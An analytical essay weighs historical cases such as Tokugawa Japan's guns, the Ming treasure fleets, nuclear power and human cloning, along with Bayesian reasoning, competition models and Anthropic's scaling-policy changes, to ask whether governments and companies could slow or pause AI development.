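The fullest recent argument that nobody can stop AI comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not keep from reaching the valley floor. They also think the order of invention is roughly fixed. This makes their claim stronger than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's completion conjecture, which concerns only what a civilisation will eventually acquire if it keeps developing technology.

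They offer two kinds of evidence. The first is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The second is that societies with no contact develop similar technologies. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found a people who also had irrigation, street grids, taxes and a standing army.

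Simultaneous invention shows that stopping one inventor seldom stops an invention. If Bell had given up, Gray would have built the telephone. But nobody was trying to stop either of them, so the example can't show what would have happened if governments had forbidden telephones.

Barnett and colleagues also describe failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but Protestantism grew. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but people smuggled the designs out. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the effort collapsed within five years.

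No state in these cases tried to give up the technology. Catholic kings wanted presses to print only books they approved of. Britain kept using its machines but wanted to keep them from competitors, much as the shogunate wanted to keep Nagahama's guns from the lords. The failures are a warning about export controls, censorship and a ban in one country while others continue, but they are less relevant to a halt that the main developers all accept.

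According to Barnett and colleagues, the true test is a technology that does something nothing else can do, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled. But Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which ended without a bomb. Some of those states could rely on American protection instead, which was a kind of substitute. Still, the bomb's overwhelming military advantage did not lead every state that considered it to build one. The weapon exists because a few states did, and a few might be enough to develop AI too.

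In *Technocalvinism*, a reply on the Cosmos Institute's blog, Drago rejects the idea that technology follows a fixed path. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but built no carts. The Greeks made a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

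These cases refute the claim that every society develops the same things in the same order. But they aren't examples of restraint, because there is no sign that anyone rejected carts as too dangerous or gave up Roman concrete on purpose. Drago's example of renewable energy is more useful. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power when it could not compete with coal, and now it can. This shows that people can steer a technology by developing a safer substitute, and Drago wants them to do this with AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. That would change the direction of AI development without necessarily slowing it.

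Drago also calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable, because whenever people hold back a technology, the position's defenders can say that it must not have offered a decisive advantage. They could answer this charge by specifying in advance which technologies offer one. They partly do so by requiring quick and overwhelming benefits with no good substitute, and AI seems to meet that description. Drago's other charge, that people who believed in inevitability would not bother to recruit engineers, is weaker. Mechanize says openly that it wants to hasten the inevitable, and a company can consistently believe that a technology is inevitable and recruit engineers to bring it about sooner.

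Other critics focused on human agency. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, concedes that humanity is not very coordinated now but argues that it could become more so, and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose its technologies. *Human agency at stake* discusses a different critique, that a few events and people have effects large enough to make technological paths diverge. Both critiques leave room for choice but leave open who would make the choice about AI.

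For a supporter of a pause, the most important part of the Mechanize essay may be its concession that delaying a technology or regulating its use "may be possible". Barnett and colleagues oppose waiting because they expect full automation to bring medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people now alive. McKibben would accept a delay in those cures. The two sides disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how much a generation of lost cures matters, and the Japanese and Ming cases don't help answer either question.

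### How often the old cases appear

Japanese guns appear in *Enough*, Maas's essay and Kelly's list, and Chinese ships appear in *Enough*, Kelly's list and the Human Progress article. Human genetic engineering or cloning comes up about as often as either, and nuclear weapons come up in nearly every work on both sides. The two older cases also tend to get less space than the modern ones. Maas gives the shogunate half a line, and Kelly gives Japan and China part of a sentence. Only the Human Progress article rests its whole argument on one of the two, the Chinese ships.

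McKibben himself seems to have moved away from the pre-modern examples. In 2003 he wrote about samurai and treasure fleets. Twenty years later, when he supported the pause letter, his examples were nuclear weapons, biological weapons and "designer babies", all from the past century. But LeCun was still using the story about printing in 2026, and Maas published a defence of pre-modern evidence that year.

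Human cloning has become a favourite modern example because even the Mechanize essay calls it a "genuine counterexample". Grace points out that countries with very different cultures have barely pursued cloning or genetically modifying people, even though they had no explicit agreement and doing so might have made them more competitive. A scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison. So restraint can spread across rival states without a conqueror or a treaty, which the Japanese case cannot show.

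Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning has been possible for only about one human generation and would take decades to give any country an advantage. A cloned child has to grow up first, whereas a company can start selling an AI model within weeks of training it. This difference is a good reason to doubt that governments would treat AI as they have treated cloning. The case of Japanese guns doesn't answer the objection either, because a lord at peace had little to gain from having the newest gun right away.

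## How much a few old cases can show

Some people in the AI industry make sweeping claims that a single historical case can refute. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on an "unstoppable" future, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who calls a coming fusion of human and machine intelligence our "destiny". They argue that such forecasts rest largely on beliefs about how history works, and much less on technical knowledge of AI. If they are right, it is fair to answer the forecasts with a historical case such as the end of the Ming treasure fleets.

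That reply doesn't show how often societies stop a technology. "Never" is false whether they stop one in two or one in a million. A government deciding whether to attempt a pause in AI needs to know roughly what the rate is, and estimating it takes a different kind of argument.

### A worked example

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, defines slowing AI as feasible if major governments would be able to impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further development of the most advanced AI posed unacceptable risks. The definition leaves aside whether they will ever come to believe this.

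Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should move someone's opinion. In its odds form, it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds someone gives before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if slowing AI is feasible, divided by its probability if slowing AI is not feasible. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and none has been measured.

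If we initially put the chance that slowing AI is feasible at 10 per cent, the odds are 1 to 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises the odds to 1.2 to 9, or a probability of 11.8 per cent. A ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent.

A ratio of 1.2 would suit a case like Tokugawa Japan. Someone might put the chance of finding at least one such episode in the past thousand years at 90 per cent if slowing AI is feasible and 75 per cent if it isn't. The figures are close because there have been so many societies and technologies that a case or two should turn up either way. The shogunate's dealings with its gunsmiths also have no direct bearing on whether governments can control chipmakers. They are relevant only through a more general question, such as how well governments can hold back a technology that people want. They are weak evidence even on that, because after 1638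 most Japanese lords had little use for new guns.

To justify a ratio of 3, a case would have to be three times as likely to occur if slowing AI is feasible as if it is not, for example 60 per cent against 20 per cent. It would have to involve a technology that was profitable, useful in war and within the ability of several rival states to build. Those states would also have to have held back because they feared the harm it could do, for as long as the proposed halt in AI would last.

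None of the old cases comes close to that, and the modern ones have gaps too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues that the world should build the means to halt dangerous AI, concedes that there are "no perfect historical analogies" for such a halt. Comparable cases often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits, while AI will probably be very useful to companies and armies well before its development has to stop. This is a reason to keep the ratio low, and it comes from a paper whose case would have been helped by a higher one.

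The same arithmetic explains why one true case can disprove the claim that no society ever gives up a usable technology, yet barely change the forecast for AI. If the claim were right, the probability of finding a society that did so would be zero. But if slowing AI is infeasible, the probability of finding one is still 75 per cent, so finding one is only weak evidence that AI can be slowed.

Many of the weak cases share an explanation, such as a weapon that lost its use or a project that cost too much, and someone who has already allowed for that explanation learns little from another example of it. Treating the cases as independent would therefore overstate the evidence. Ten independent cases with a ratio of 1.2 each would multiply to about 6.2 and raise the 10 per cent to 41, but 160 of them would give odds of roughly 500 billion to one that slowing AI is feasible, which nobody should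 believe. Failures also count, with ratios below 1. If the collapse of American controls on encryption has a ratio of 0.8, it slightly more than cancels the Japanese case.

A reader's starting estimate also matters more than any of these cases. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 moves one reader from 50 per cent to about 55, and another from 10 per cent to just under 12. They disagree about AI because of what they believe about chips, companies and governments now, and agreeing on every detail of Tokugawa history would not settle that disagreement.

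### Missing records and chosen stories

Maas claims that dropped technologies leave few traces, so historians undercount restraint. Present-day AI projects offer a way to check this. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched the 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents and found 91 (about 4 per cent) in which an organisation had abandoned a system. In 77 of these, the system was already in use when it was abandoned. The researchers then surveyed practitioners, who described twelve more abandoned projects. Nine of those had stopped before release, at stages such as defining the problem, collecting data or evaluating the model.

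The survey had only 28 usable responses, all from volunteers, and a database of incidents is unlikely to include systems that nobody released. Still, the contrast is what Maas would predict. If projects from the past few years can disappear from public view, a weapon that some ministry rejected in 1650 is unlikely to be remembered.

The survey is less helpful to him on motives. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the 91 database cases but in only 3 of the 17 survey cases, which comprise 12 abandoned projects and 5 that went ahead although the practitioner thought they should not have. Practitioners mostly blamed technical difficulties, a lack of resources and internal politics. If the past was similar, most of the missing cases are projects that ran out of money or didn't work. Counting them would show that many technologies go unbuilt, but not that people often hold back from dangerous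 ones.

Abandonment is often temporary, too. Chappidi and Singh excluded many database entries because the systems had been brought back. Uber, for instance, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. A list of abandoned technologies compiled during the suspension could have included a project that was still going.

A different bias favours the case for restraint. Writers pick Japan's guns and China's ships from many centuries and most of the world because they make good stories. Someone who searches that widely for a striking example will almost certainly find one, whatever the truth about AI, and this pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. A case from a random sample of technologies would be stronger evidence.

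Some of the chosen stories are also wrong, and even the risk of this weakens a good case, because what reaches a modern reader is a story about an event. Take the imaginary case with a ratio of 3, which had a 60 per cent chance of happening if slowing AI is feasible and 20 per cent if not. Suppose that people always tell the story when the event happened, and that when it didn't, there is still an even chance that someone tells it anyway, as may have occurred with the Ottoman decrees on printing. The probability of hearing the story is then

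0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

if slowing AI is feasible, and

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

if it is not. The ratio drops from 3 to about 1.3, and the posterior probability from 25 per cent to 13. Checking the archives can therefore matter more than finding another case.

Maas's list of about 160 candidates has both biases. Maas has added subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well each case transfers to advanced AI. The ratings help in deciding which cases to study next, but estimating how often restraint works would also require the total number of attempts, which is missing. If all 160 were successes, restraint would work half the time if there were 320 attempts, but only one time in a hundred if there were 16,000.

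Nobody has settled what should count as an attempt, either. Sandberg lists several that went badly. The American music and film industries backed bills in Congress to outlaw the phonograph and the video recorder, and got at most a tax on recording media. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers urged it to. The ban succeeded if its aim was to protect two generations of farmers, but not if it was to get rid of margarine.

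We have no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. A better study would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every weapon an army was considering in a given year, and find out what happened to each one. It would miss the ideas that never reached the list, but it would show how often each outcome occurred among those that did.

### Whether pre-modern cases count at all

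Some scholars would give the Japanese and Chinese cases almost no weight, because they think technology developed differently before capitalism. The classic source for this view is the economist Robert Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He thought that technologies of production follow a roughly fixed sequence, in which a society must have the hand-mill before the steam-mill and electricity before nuclear power. He offered three pieces of evidence: inventors often make the same discovery at the same time, inventions rarely leap far ahead of existing knowledge, and people can predict technical progress in broad outline. He argued that the sequence comes from what people know and what they can make. James Watt, for example, understood steam, but he and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to get a piston to fit its cylinder.

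A society could ignore this sequence if it had no interest in better ways of producing things. Heilbroner observed that the Chinese had built up great expertise in some fields while neglecting production, and said he did not know why. This changed once markets let buyers and sellers decide which inventions spread. Technical change then became an impersonal force, with what he called an "automatic" aspect. In a later essay he wrote that an "economic force field" makes the path of technology much easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome.

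If he was right, the shogunate's success with guns is weak evidence about a world in which companies compete to sell AI. But he saw technological determinism as a problem of a period in which "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary", and expected it to last until the public had far more control than it had in 1967. Someone who wants to slow AI could accept nearly all of this and use it to argue for building those agencies.

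Maas's *No True Scotland* (2026) is a reply to people who exclude pre-modern evidence. The title plays on a familiar fallacy, in which someone protects the claim that no Scotsman does a certain thing by denying that those who do it are true Scotsmen. In the same way, a determinist can protect the claim that all technological civilisations follow one path by denying that the exceptions were truly technological. Maas goes through five tests that might separate the real ones from the rest:

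- **Familiar trappings**, such as stone monuments, roads and a standing army. This is circular, since a civilisation defined by certain technologies will of course have them.
- **Lasting art.** This favours whoever built in stone. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers at Peshawar, between 400 and 700 feet tall, which lightning eventually burned to nothing.
- **Good treatment of their people.** Oppressive societies had technologies too, and historians can hardly leave them out.
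- **Survival against rivals.** This selects the winners, and states with advanced technology sometimes fell to enemies who lacked it.
- **A contribution to the Industrial Revolution.** Historians disagree about whether coal, a large population, printing or a culture of improvement mattered most, so they also disagree about which societies contributed.

He recommends admitting pre-modern societies as evidence and then weighing each case. He also points out that slow change can help historians, because the effects of one invention have time to show before the next arrives.

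This argument works against anyone who dismisses a case merely for being old. It is especially strong against Barnett and colleagues, who cite the Aztecs as evidence that isolated societies converge on the same technologies. Having used that case, they can't consistently reject Tokugawa Japan for being pre-modern.

Maas's reply to Heilbroner is much weaker. Maas objects to the fifth test because nobody knows which earlier technologies led to industry. But Heilbroner's argument depends on the pressures on people who make and sell things, so it doesn't require that knowledge. Those pressures can differ greatly between periods even if no sharp line divides one period from the next. Maas also grants that we can learn more from recent societies, because they are more like present ones. So his argument gives a reason not to set the likelihood ratio for Japan at exactly 1, but no reason to raise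 it to 3.

Heilbroner's idea is more useful as a question to ask about each case than as a cut-off date. Ming officials could end the treasure fleets, which the court funded, but their sea bans never fully stopped merchants who sailed for profit. The merchants' trade is the part of the story that most resembles a market economy.

### The completion conjecture

Even a perfectly documented case of a society giving up a technology would not weaken the technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom (2009) proposed in *The Future of Humanity*. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Bostrom said it could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people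 might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues in general.

The conjecture has no deadline. Bostrom accepts that funding can bring some capabilities sooner than others and that whole regions have stagnated or regressed for long periods, but he expects neglected capabilities to arrive in the end, perhaps by an indirect route or because general progress makes them easy. Sandberg mentions Charles Babbage, who planned a mechanical calculating machine in the 1820s. Engineers didn't build most of it until 1991, although the precision available in Babbage's day would probably have been enough. By 1991, electronic computers had long provided the capability by another route.

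A temporary renunciation therefore doesn't count against the conjecture. Japan's neglect of new gun designs ended in the 1850s, and two centuries is a short time on Bostrom's scale. Even a permanent renunciation wouldn't refute the conjecture if the society had already used the technology, because the conjecture is about whether people ever obtain a capability. The Japanese had obtained guns by the 1540s. A counterexample would be something important that people could have built but never did. No historian can confirm one while research continues, because someone might still build it.

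The conjecture, like Kelly's claim that bans only postpone a technology, counts against a permanent halt to AI but not against a pause. Bostrom also says that people may not use a capability they have, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. In Sandberg's example, if people had invented vaccines before they began making long sea voyages, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships carried to the Americas. Delaying a dangerous technology is therefore useful if a protective one arrives in the meantime, even if the dangerous one still follows.

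### When bans work

The likelihood ratio for an old case depends on whether it succeeded for reasons that also apply to AI, which requires some account of what those reasons are. Sandberg compared about a dozen attempts to restrict technologies, most of them modern, and found that bans can work under three conditions:

1. The technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious.
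2. Few people want it, or nobody does.
3. There is a single point of decision and enforcement.

Bans tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives to get it are strong, or when many regulators, developers or customers are involved.

His examples illustrate each condition. Governments could not keep the basic science of nuclear weapons secret, but they could restrict the raw materials and key components. Bans on human reproductive cloning have held, he thinks, simply because very few people want it. The United States found something close to a single point of enforcement for online gambling in 2006, when it stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Research on human embryos had no such point. In 1996 Congress barred federal money for work that destroys embryos, but private funders carried on and several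 states funded the research themselves.

Sandberg drew these conditions from his examples, so it is no surprise that they fit. He set the Chinese sea bans aside as too doubtful, which makes the older cases a small separate check:

| Case | Large, visible infrastructure | Few who want it | Single point of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming treasure fleets | Yes, the court's shipyards | Yes, outside the palace | Yes, the court |
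| Private trade under the sea bans | No, small boats could carry it | No | No, local officials often tolerated it |
| Tokugawa guns | Partly, since village smiths also made them | Partly, since farmers still wanted them | Partly, since some lords evaded the rules |

The outcomes match the conditions: the fleets stopped, private trade continued, and guns declined without disappearing. But three cases from two countries can't show which condition matters most, or whether a ban can survive if one of them is missing.

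Sandberg adds that "None of the bans have been watertight." A ban that some people evade can still slow a technology, particularly because, as he finds, bans affect research and commercial development more than the technology itself. Researchers mostly work in the open and want funding and prestige, and companies avoid legal trouble. But evasion is far more serious if one hidden project could cause the catastrophe that the ban was meant to prevent. Training the largest AI models requires conspicuous infrastructure, but many companies and governments want those models.

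## Rivals, trade and profit

Sandberg thinks human cloning is easy to ban because hardly anyone wants it. But many people want AI. Governments want it partly because rival governments are getting it, and companies want it because it sells. The historical cases mostly involved only one of these pressures at a time. The shogunate had almost no armed rivals for two centuries, while the Ming court faced merchants who could grow rich by breaking its rules.

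### How competition narrows the choice

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has proposed a theory, military-economic adaptationism, of why competition makes some technologies hard to refuse. Some ways of organising a society and its tools make it richer or better armed than others do. A state that chooses a weaker arrangement may lose land or markets to a stronger neighbour, or it may copy the neighbour to avoid losing them. In either case the weaker arrangement becomes rarer. Societies under this pressure end up with similar technologies, even if nobody in them wanted that.

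The theory leaves some room for choice. Dafoe thinks that scholars who stress human decisions and those who stress the force of technology can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they look at. A village could decide who should have a gun, and a shogun could keep the matchlock for generations. Over a longer period and a wider area, it mattered more that other countries had better guns.

One case can't test this well, because whenever a society holds back, a defender of the theory can say that competition must have been too weak. A proper test has to measure competition separately from technology, which Milner and Solstad tried to do in *Technological Change and the International System*.

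They used records of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. For each technology, they calculated how fast its use per person grew each year. They stopped counting a technology once its heaviest user began to give it up, so that a country sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived would not appear technologically backward.

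To measure competition, they first worked out each state's average share of the world's population, city-dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel. They then calculated how concentrated these shares were:

concentration = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here πᵢ is state i's share, and n is the number of states. The result is 0 if all states are equally strong and 1 if one state has everything. In practice it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. Milner and Solstad treat a low figure as a sign of stronger competition, because evenly matched states are more likely to challenge one another.

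Countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. A fall in concentration of one standard deviation (0.04) raised yearly growth in adoption by an estimated 1.3 percentage points, from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent (the coefficient was −0.336). Leaving out televisions and cash machines, which are little help against a foreign enemy, made the link roughly a fifth stronger.

Their explanation is a model in which a government chooses how much to support a new technology, from s = 0 (blocking it) to s = 1. "Firms" stand for everyone who would lose from the technology, and "consumers" for everyone who would gain. Both offer the government money or votes. It ends up choosing the s that maximises

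3V(s; τ) + g_f(s) + g_c(s).

As s rises, the firms' benefit, g_f, falls and the consumers' benefit, g_c, rises. V is each party's expected payoff from disputes with other countries, and it rises with s because better technology makes a country harder to beat. It counts three times because a defeat hurts the government, the firms and the consumers. The competitiveness of the world, τ, is the probability of a dispute divided by the spread of strength among possible opponents. The higher τ is, the more safety each step in technology adds, and the less the firms' objections matter.

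Milner and Solstad illustrate this with Sweden, whose parliament spent more than 25 years debating and rejecting public money for railways. Some opponents thought trains might spread cholera, and large landowners feared that industry would weaken them politically. Swedes already knew that railways could move troops. Then the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, more than a thousand miles away, and parliament soon agreed to invest. A future finance minister compared railways to fortifications. In the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15 per cent of government revenue on building them.

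With 82,567 observations, the main analysis looks more solid than it is, because concentration has only one value per year. That leaves only 188 values, each close to the one before. Milner and Solstad repeated the analysis on yearly averages and found the same link. They also found that changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round. That makes coincidence less likely, though two centuries contain only a few big shifts in the balance of power.

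Their findings are also about adoption, the spread of technologies that already exist. They found no link between concentration and the invention of the same twenty technologies. This matters for AI because a pause would mainly stop companies from developing new models. The study is good evidence that a country would struggle to do without AI that its rivals already use, but much weaker evidence that rivalry will force anyone to build the next system.

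### Japan with and without rivals

Until Commodore Perry's ships arrived in 1853, the year the Crimean War began, Japan was close to the limiting case of Milner and Solstad's model, in which the probability of a dispute is zero. In that case V drops out, and the government has only domestic interests to balance. The shogun wanted lords who could not fight him, the lords had other uses for their money, and farmers wanted guns to keep boar off their crops. As a result, Japan had many old guns but hardly any new designs.

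Perry's arrival raised the probability of a dispute, and the shogunate soon began to rearm. Rivalry inside Japan returned when the domains rearmed too. Dafoe's theory predicts this sequence, but Milner and Solstad's data begin in 1820, too late to test the theory on most of the Tokugawa period.

China provides a rough check on the Japanese case, because it had different rulers and different rules on weapons. According to a review of Tonio Andrade's book *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), Europeans improved their guns, powder and ammunition during a century of warfare that ended with Napoleon, but the Chinese did not, because they had long been at relative peace. After a series of rebellions and defeat by Britain in the first Opium War, the Chinese built shipyards, arms factories and an armoured steam fleet. Japan and China had different gun policies, yet both stopped improving their guns during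 a long peace and started again after a shock from abroad. This is further evidence that peace did more than the shogunate's licences to hold back Japanese guns.

But China then lost a war to Japan in 1894–95 despite having bought advanced weapons, and Andrade attributes the defeat to political institutions rather than inferior technology. The outcome of competition depends on the whole society, so it is hard to say in advance which technology a state needs to survive.

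A rival also pushes a state to develop or keep a technology only if that technology is useful against the rival. The Ming court gave up its ocean-going fleets while the Mongols threatened its northern border, and large ships were no help against cavalry. AI is unlikely to escape this pressure, since governments can use it in intelligence, weapons and cyberattacks as well as in the economy that pays for them.

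### The United States and China

The United States and China are in a very different position from Japan's. Each has a powerful rival that it cannot disarm, and both have companies building advanced AI. If one paused alone for six months, the other could carry on, and a lead of only a few months would be gone. The government that paused would then be under pressure to resume early.

A contest between two powerful states might still be easier to restrain than one among many. Milner and Solstad point out that when a few countries hold most of the power, they can more easily agree to keep a technology from others. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology. Milner and Solstad expect this to matter most for the most advanced technologies, such as the machines that make computer chips, and concede that their main theory may fit those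 less well.

But the two superpowers were restraining other countries while they went on building their own weapons. Washington and Beijing could likewise keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and smaller states while racing each other, which would slow its spread but not its development.

Companies face a similar problem. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that promise when it took effect on 24 February. Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one paused to add safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its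 ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It kept some promises that apply whatever its competitors do, and turned the more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also had a commercial interest in this conclusion, so its argument is not neutral evidence of what competition forces a company to do.

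Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version also allowed this whenever a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. Because the commitment had come to depend on competitors well before February, the change that month is not a clear case of competition breaking a firm commitment.

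The February policy still allows delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, it will hold back until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will hold back until its own safeguards are at least as good.

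Suppose two evenly matched companies both adopted these rules. If both had strong safeguards, neither could drop them without having to delay. But if both had weak safeguards, neither rule would apply, and both could carry on. So the rules can keep strong safeguards in place, but someone else, most obviously a government, would have to get the companies to introduce those safeguards first.

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down slightly anyway. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), it put off the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security. News reports differ on what it delayed. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay in training, but *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes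 a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would reduce sales sooner.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on news of the pause. They had been trading for less than two weeks, so the rise may be a poor guide to how investors would react to a longer halt. The six-week pause is also only about a quarter as long as the one the 2023 open letter asked for. Still, the episode shows that competition leaves a leading company at least some room to slow down by itself.

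### Smugglers and farmers

Ming China had no serious rival at sea when it banned private overseas trade, but people broke the ban anyway because smuggling was so profitable that patrols could not easily stop it. Siu estimates that the court made a gross profit of 700 to 1,900 per cent on pepper. At 700 per cent, a cargo that cost 100 ounces of silver sold for 800, so a smuggler with the same margin could lose seven cargoes out of eight and still recover what he had paid for the pepper. At 1,900 per cent, he could lose nineteen out of twenty.

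Private merchants also had to pay for ships and crews, and they risked punishment, so in practice they could not have afforded such losses. But when patrols seize more pepper, its price rises and the cargoes that get through earn more, which partly offsets the deterrent effect of enforcement.

The court also relied for enforcement on coastal officials, many of whom wanted the trade and kept winning exemptions. In 1567 it legalised private overseas trade, but only partly, through a licensed port where it could still watch the trade it had given up on stopping.

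Farmers also weakened the Japanese gun controls. In the domain of Matsumoto, inspectors in the 1680s left villagers with 540 guns: 439 for scaring animals off the fields, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence. The authorities lived off taxes on the harvest, so they had their own reason to let farmers protect it with guns. As farmland spread into wilder country in the eighteenth century, officials encouraged villages to ask for as many guns as their crops needed.

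Both governments began with broad restrictions and later licensed the profitable uses. The restrictions still partly succeeded. Japanese villagers kept thousands of guns but almost never shot at anyone with them, which was the shogunate's main concern. The two cases are therefore better precedents for regulating the use of AI than for halting its development.

However, the shogunate had an easier job than a modern regulator. A farmer with an old matchlock was no threat to Edo, and his gun was easy to tell apart from a lord's order for hundreds. Harmless and dangerous uses of AI are harder to separate, because the same model that helps a company find flaws in its own software can help a criminal find them in someone else's.

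### Why a ban on AI would cost more

The profits in AI are far larger than a gunsmith or pepper smuggler could have made. OpenAI's annualised revenue alone (recent sales scaled up to a full year) has reached tens of billions of dollars. AI is also a general-purpose technology, which means it has uses across most of the economy, as electricity does. It is useful to programmers, doctors, lawyers, advertisers and chemists, and to the governments that would have to ban it.

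Revenue is only a rough guide to the economic loss from a ban. Customers presumably gain more from AI than they pay for it, which makes the loss larger. But without AI they would spend some of that money on other software or on staff, which would offset part of the loss.

Countries lose more by banning a general-purpose technology than by banning a weapon, even if the two earn the same amount. Much of a weapon's value lies in having more or better ones than the enemy, so if both sides give up the same number, neither is weaker than before and both save money. But medicines and software are just as useful to a country when its rival has them too, so both countries are poorer if they give them up.

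Grace's model of an arms race, in which p is the probability that building destroys everything, can show the difference. Keep her costs and gains, but add a civilian benefit, b, which a builder receives if disaster does not strike. If both players build, each can expect

−1 − 10p + b(1 − p),

compared with 0 if both hold back. A player who builds alone can expect 9 − 20p + b(1 − p). The table compares three values of b, which are as invented as Grace's own numbers.

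| Civilian benefit (b) | Both do better by holding back if p is | One gains by building alone if p is |
|---|---|---|
| 0, a pure weapon | any value | below 0.45 |
| 1 | above 0 | below 0.48 |
| 5 | above 0.27 | below 0.56 |

Two rivals should always prefer a mutual ban on the pure weapon, which has no civilian benefit, because a ban saves them the cost of building it. When the civilian benefit is 5, they should want a ban only if they put the chance of disaster above 27 per cent. The civilian benefit also makes it more tempting to build while the other holds back, but this effect is much smaller.

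A ban on something widely used also provokes more opposition. Weapons have few buyers besides governments, so a treaty mostly upsets armies and arms manufacturers, while a broad ban on AI would upset companies in almost every industry and their customers. In Milner and Solstad's model, the government hears from both the people who would lose by a new technology and those who would gain. Many of the richest firms stand to gain from AI, so opposition to it would have to come largely from workers and voters.

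### Nuclear power and other industries held back

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks people exaggerate what it would take to resist all this money. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he asks the reader to imagine someone in 1978 who learns that the United States will not start and finish another nuclear power plant until 2023. That person might expect a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were no longer worth building. Nuclear power's share of the country's electricity stayed at about 20 per cent, far below the 55.8 per cent that the government had forecast in 1973 for the year 2000, and the rest of the economy went on growing.

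Heninger is answering writers who think a long halt to AI would require a worldwide police state, including Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the Mechanize essay. Barnett allowed that ordinary regulation might hold AI back for 50 years, and doubted only that it could do so for a thousand. Heninger agrees that most of the evidence is for pauses of about 50 years.

He also argues that one country's rules can slow a technology everywhere. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation breaks up such a cluster, it seldom re-forms abroad. Even the countries still building nuclear plants use designs from before 1970. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some rules and approved vaccines before the West did, but their vaccines were less effective. Heninger argues that this was because the best medical research was still in the West.

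Nuclear power is a much better case than Japanese guns for testing whether a country can hold back from a profitable technology. The United States was a rich democracy with open borders and companies that wanted to build nuclear plants, yet it held back for decades without a conqueror to force it. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, switching from coal to nuclear power could save the country tens of billions of dollars a year. That is comparable to OpenAI's revenue.

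But it was unclear who would have gained from the savings. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been cleaner air, which no company can charge for. According to the same article, this uncertainty is the biggest reason to doubt that such cases show resistance to a strong temptation. The article predicts that the value of AI will be easier to capture, and investors seem to agree, since Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI in 2023.

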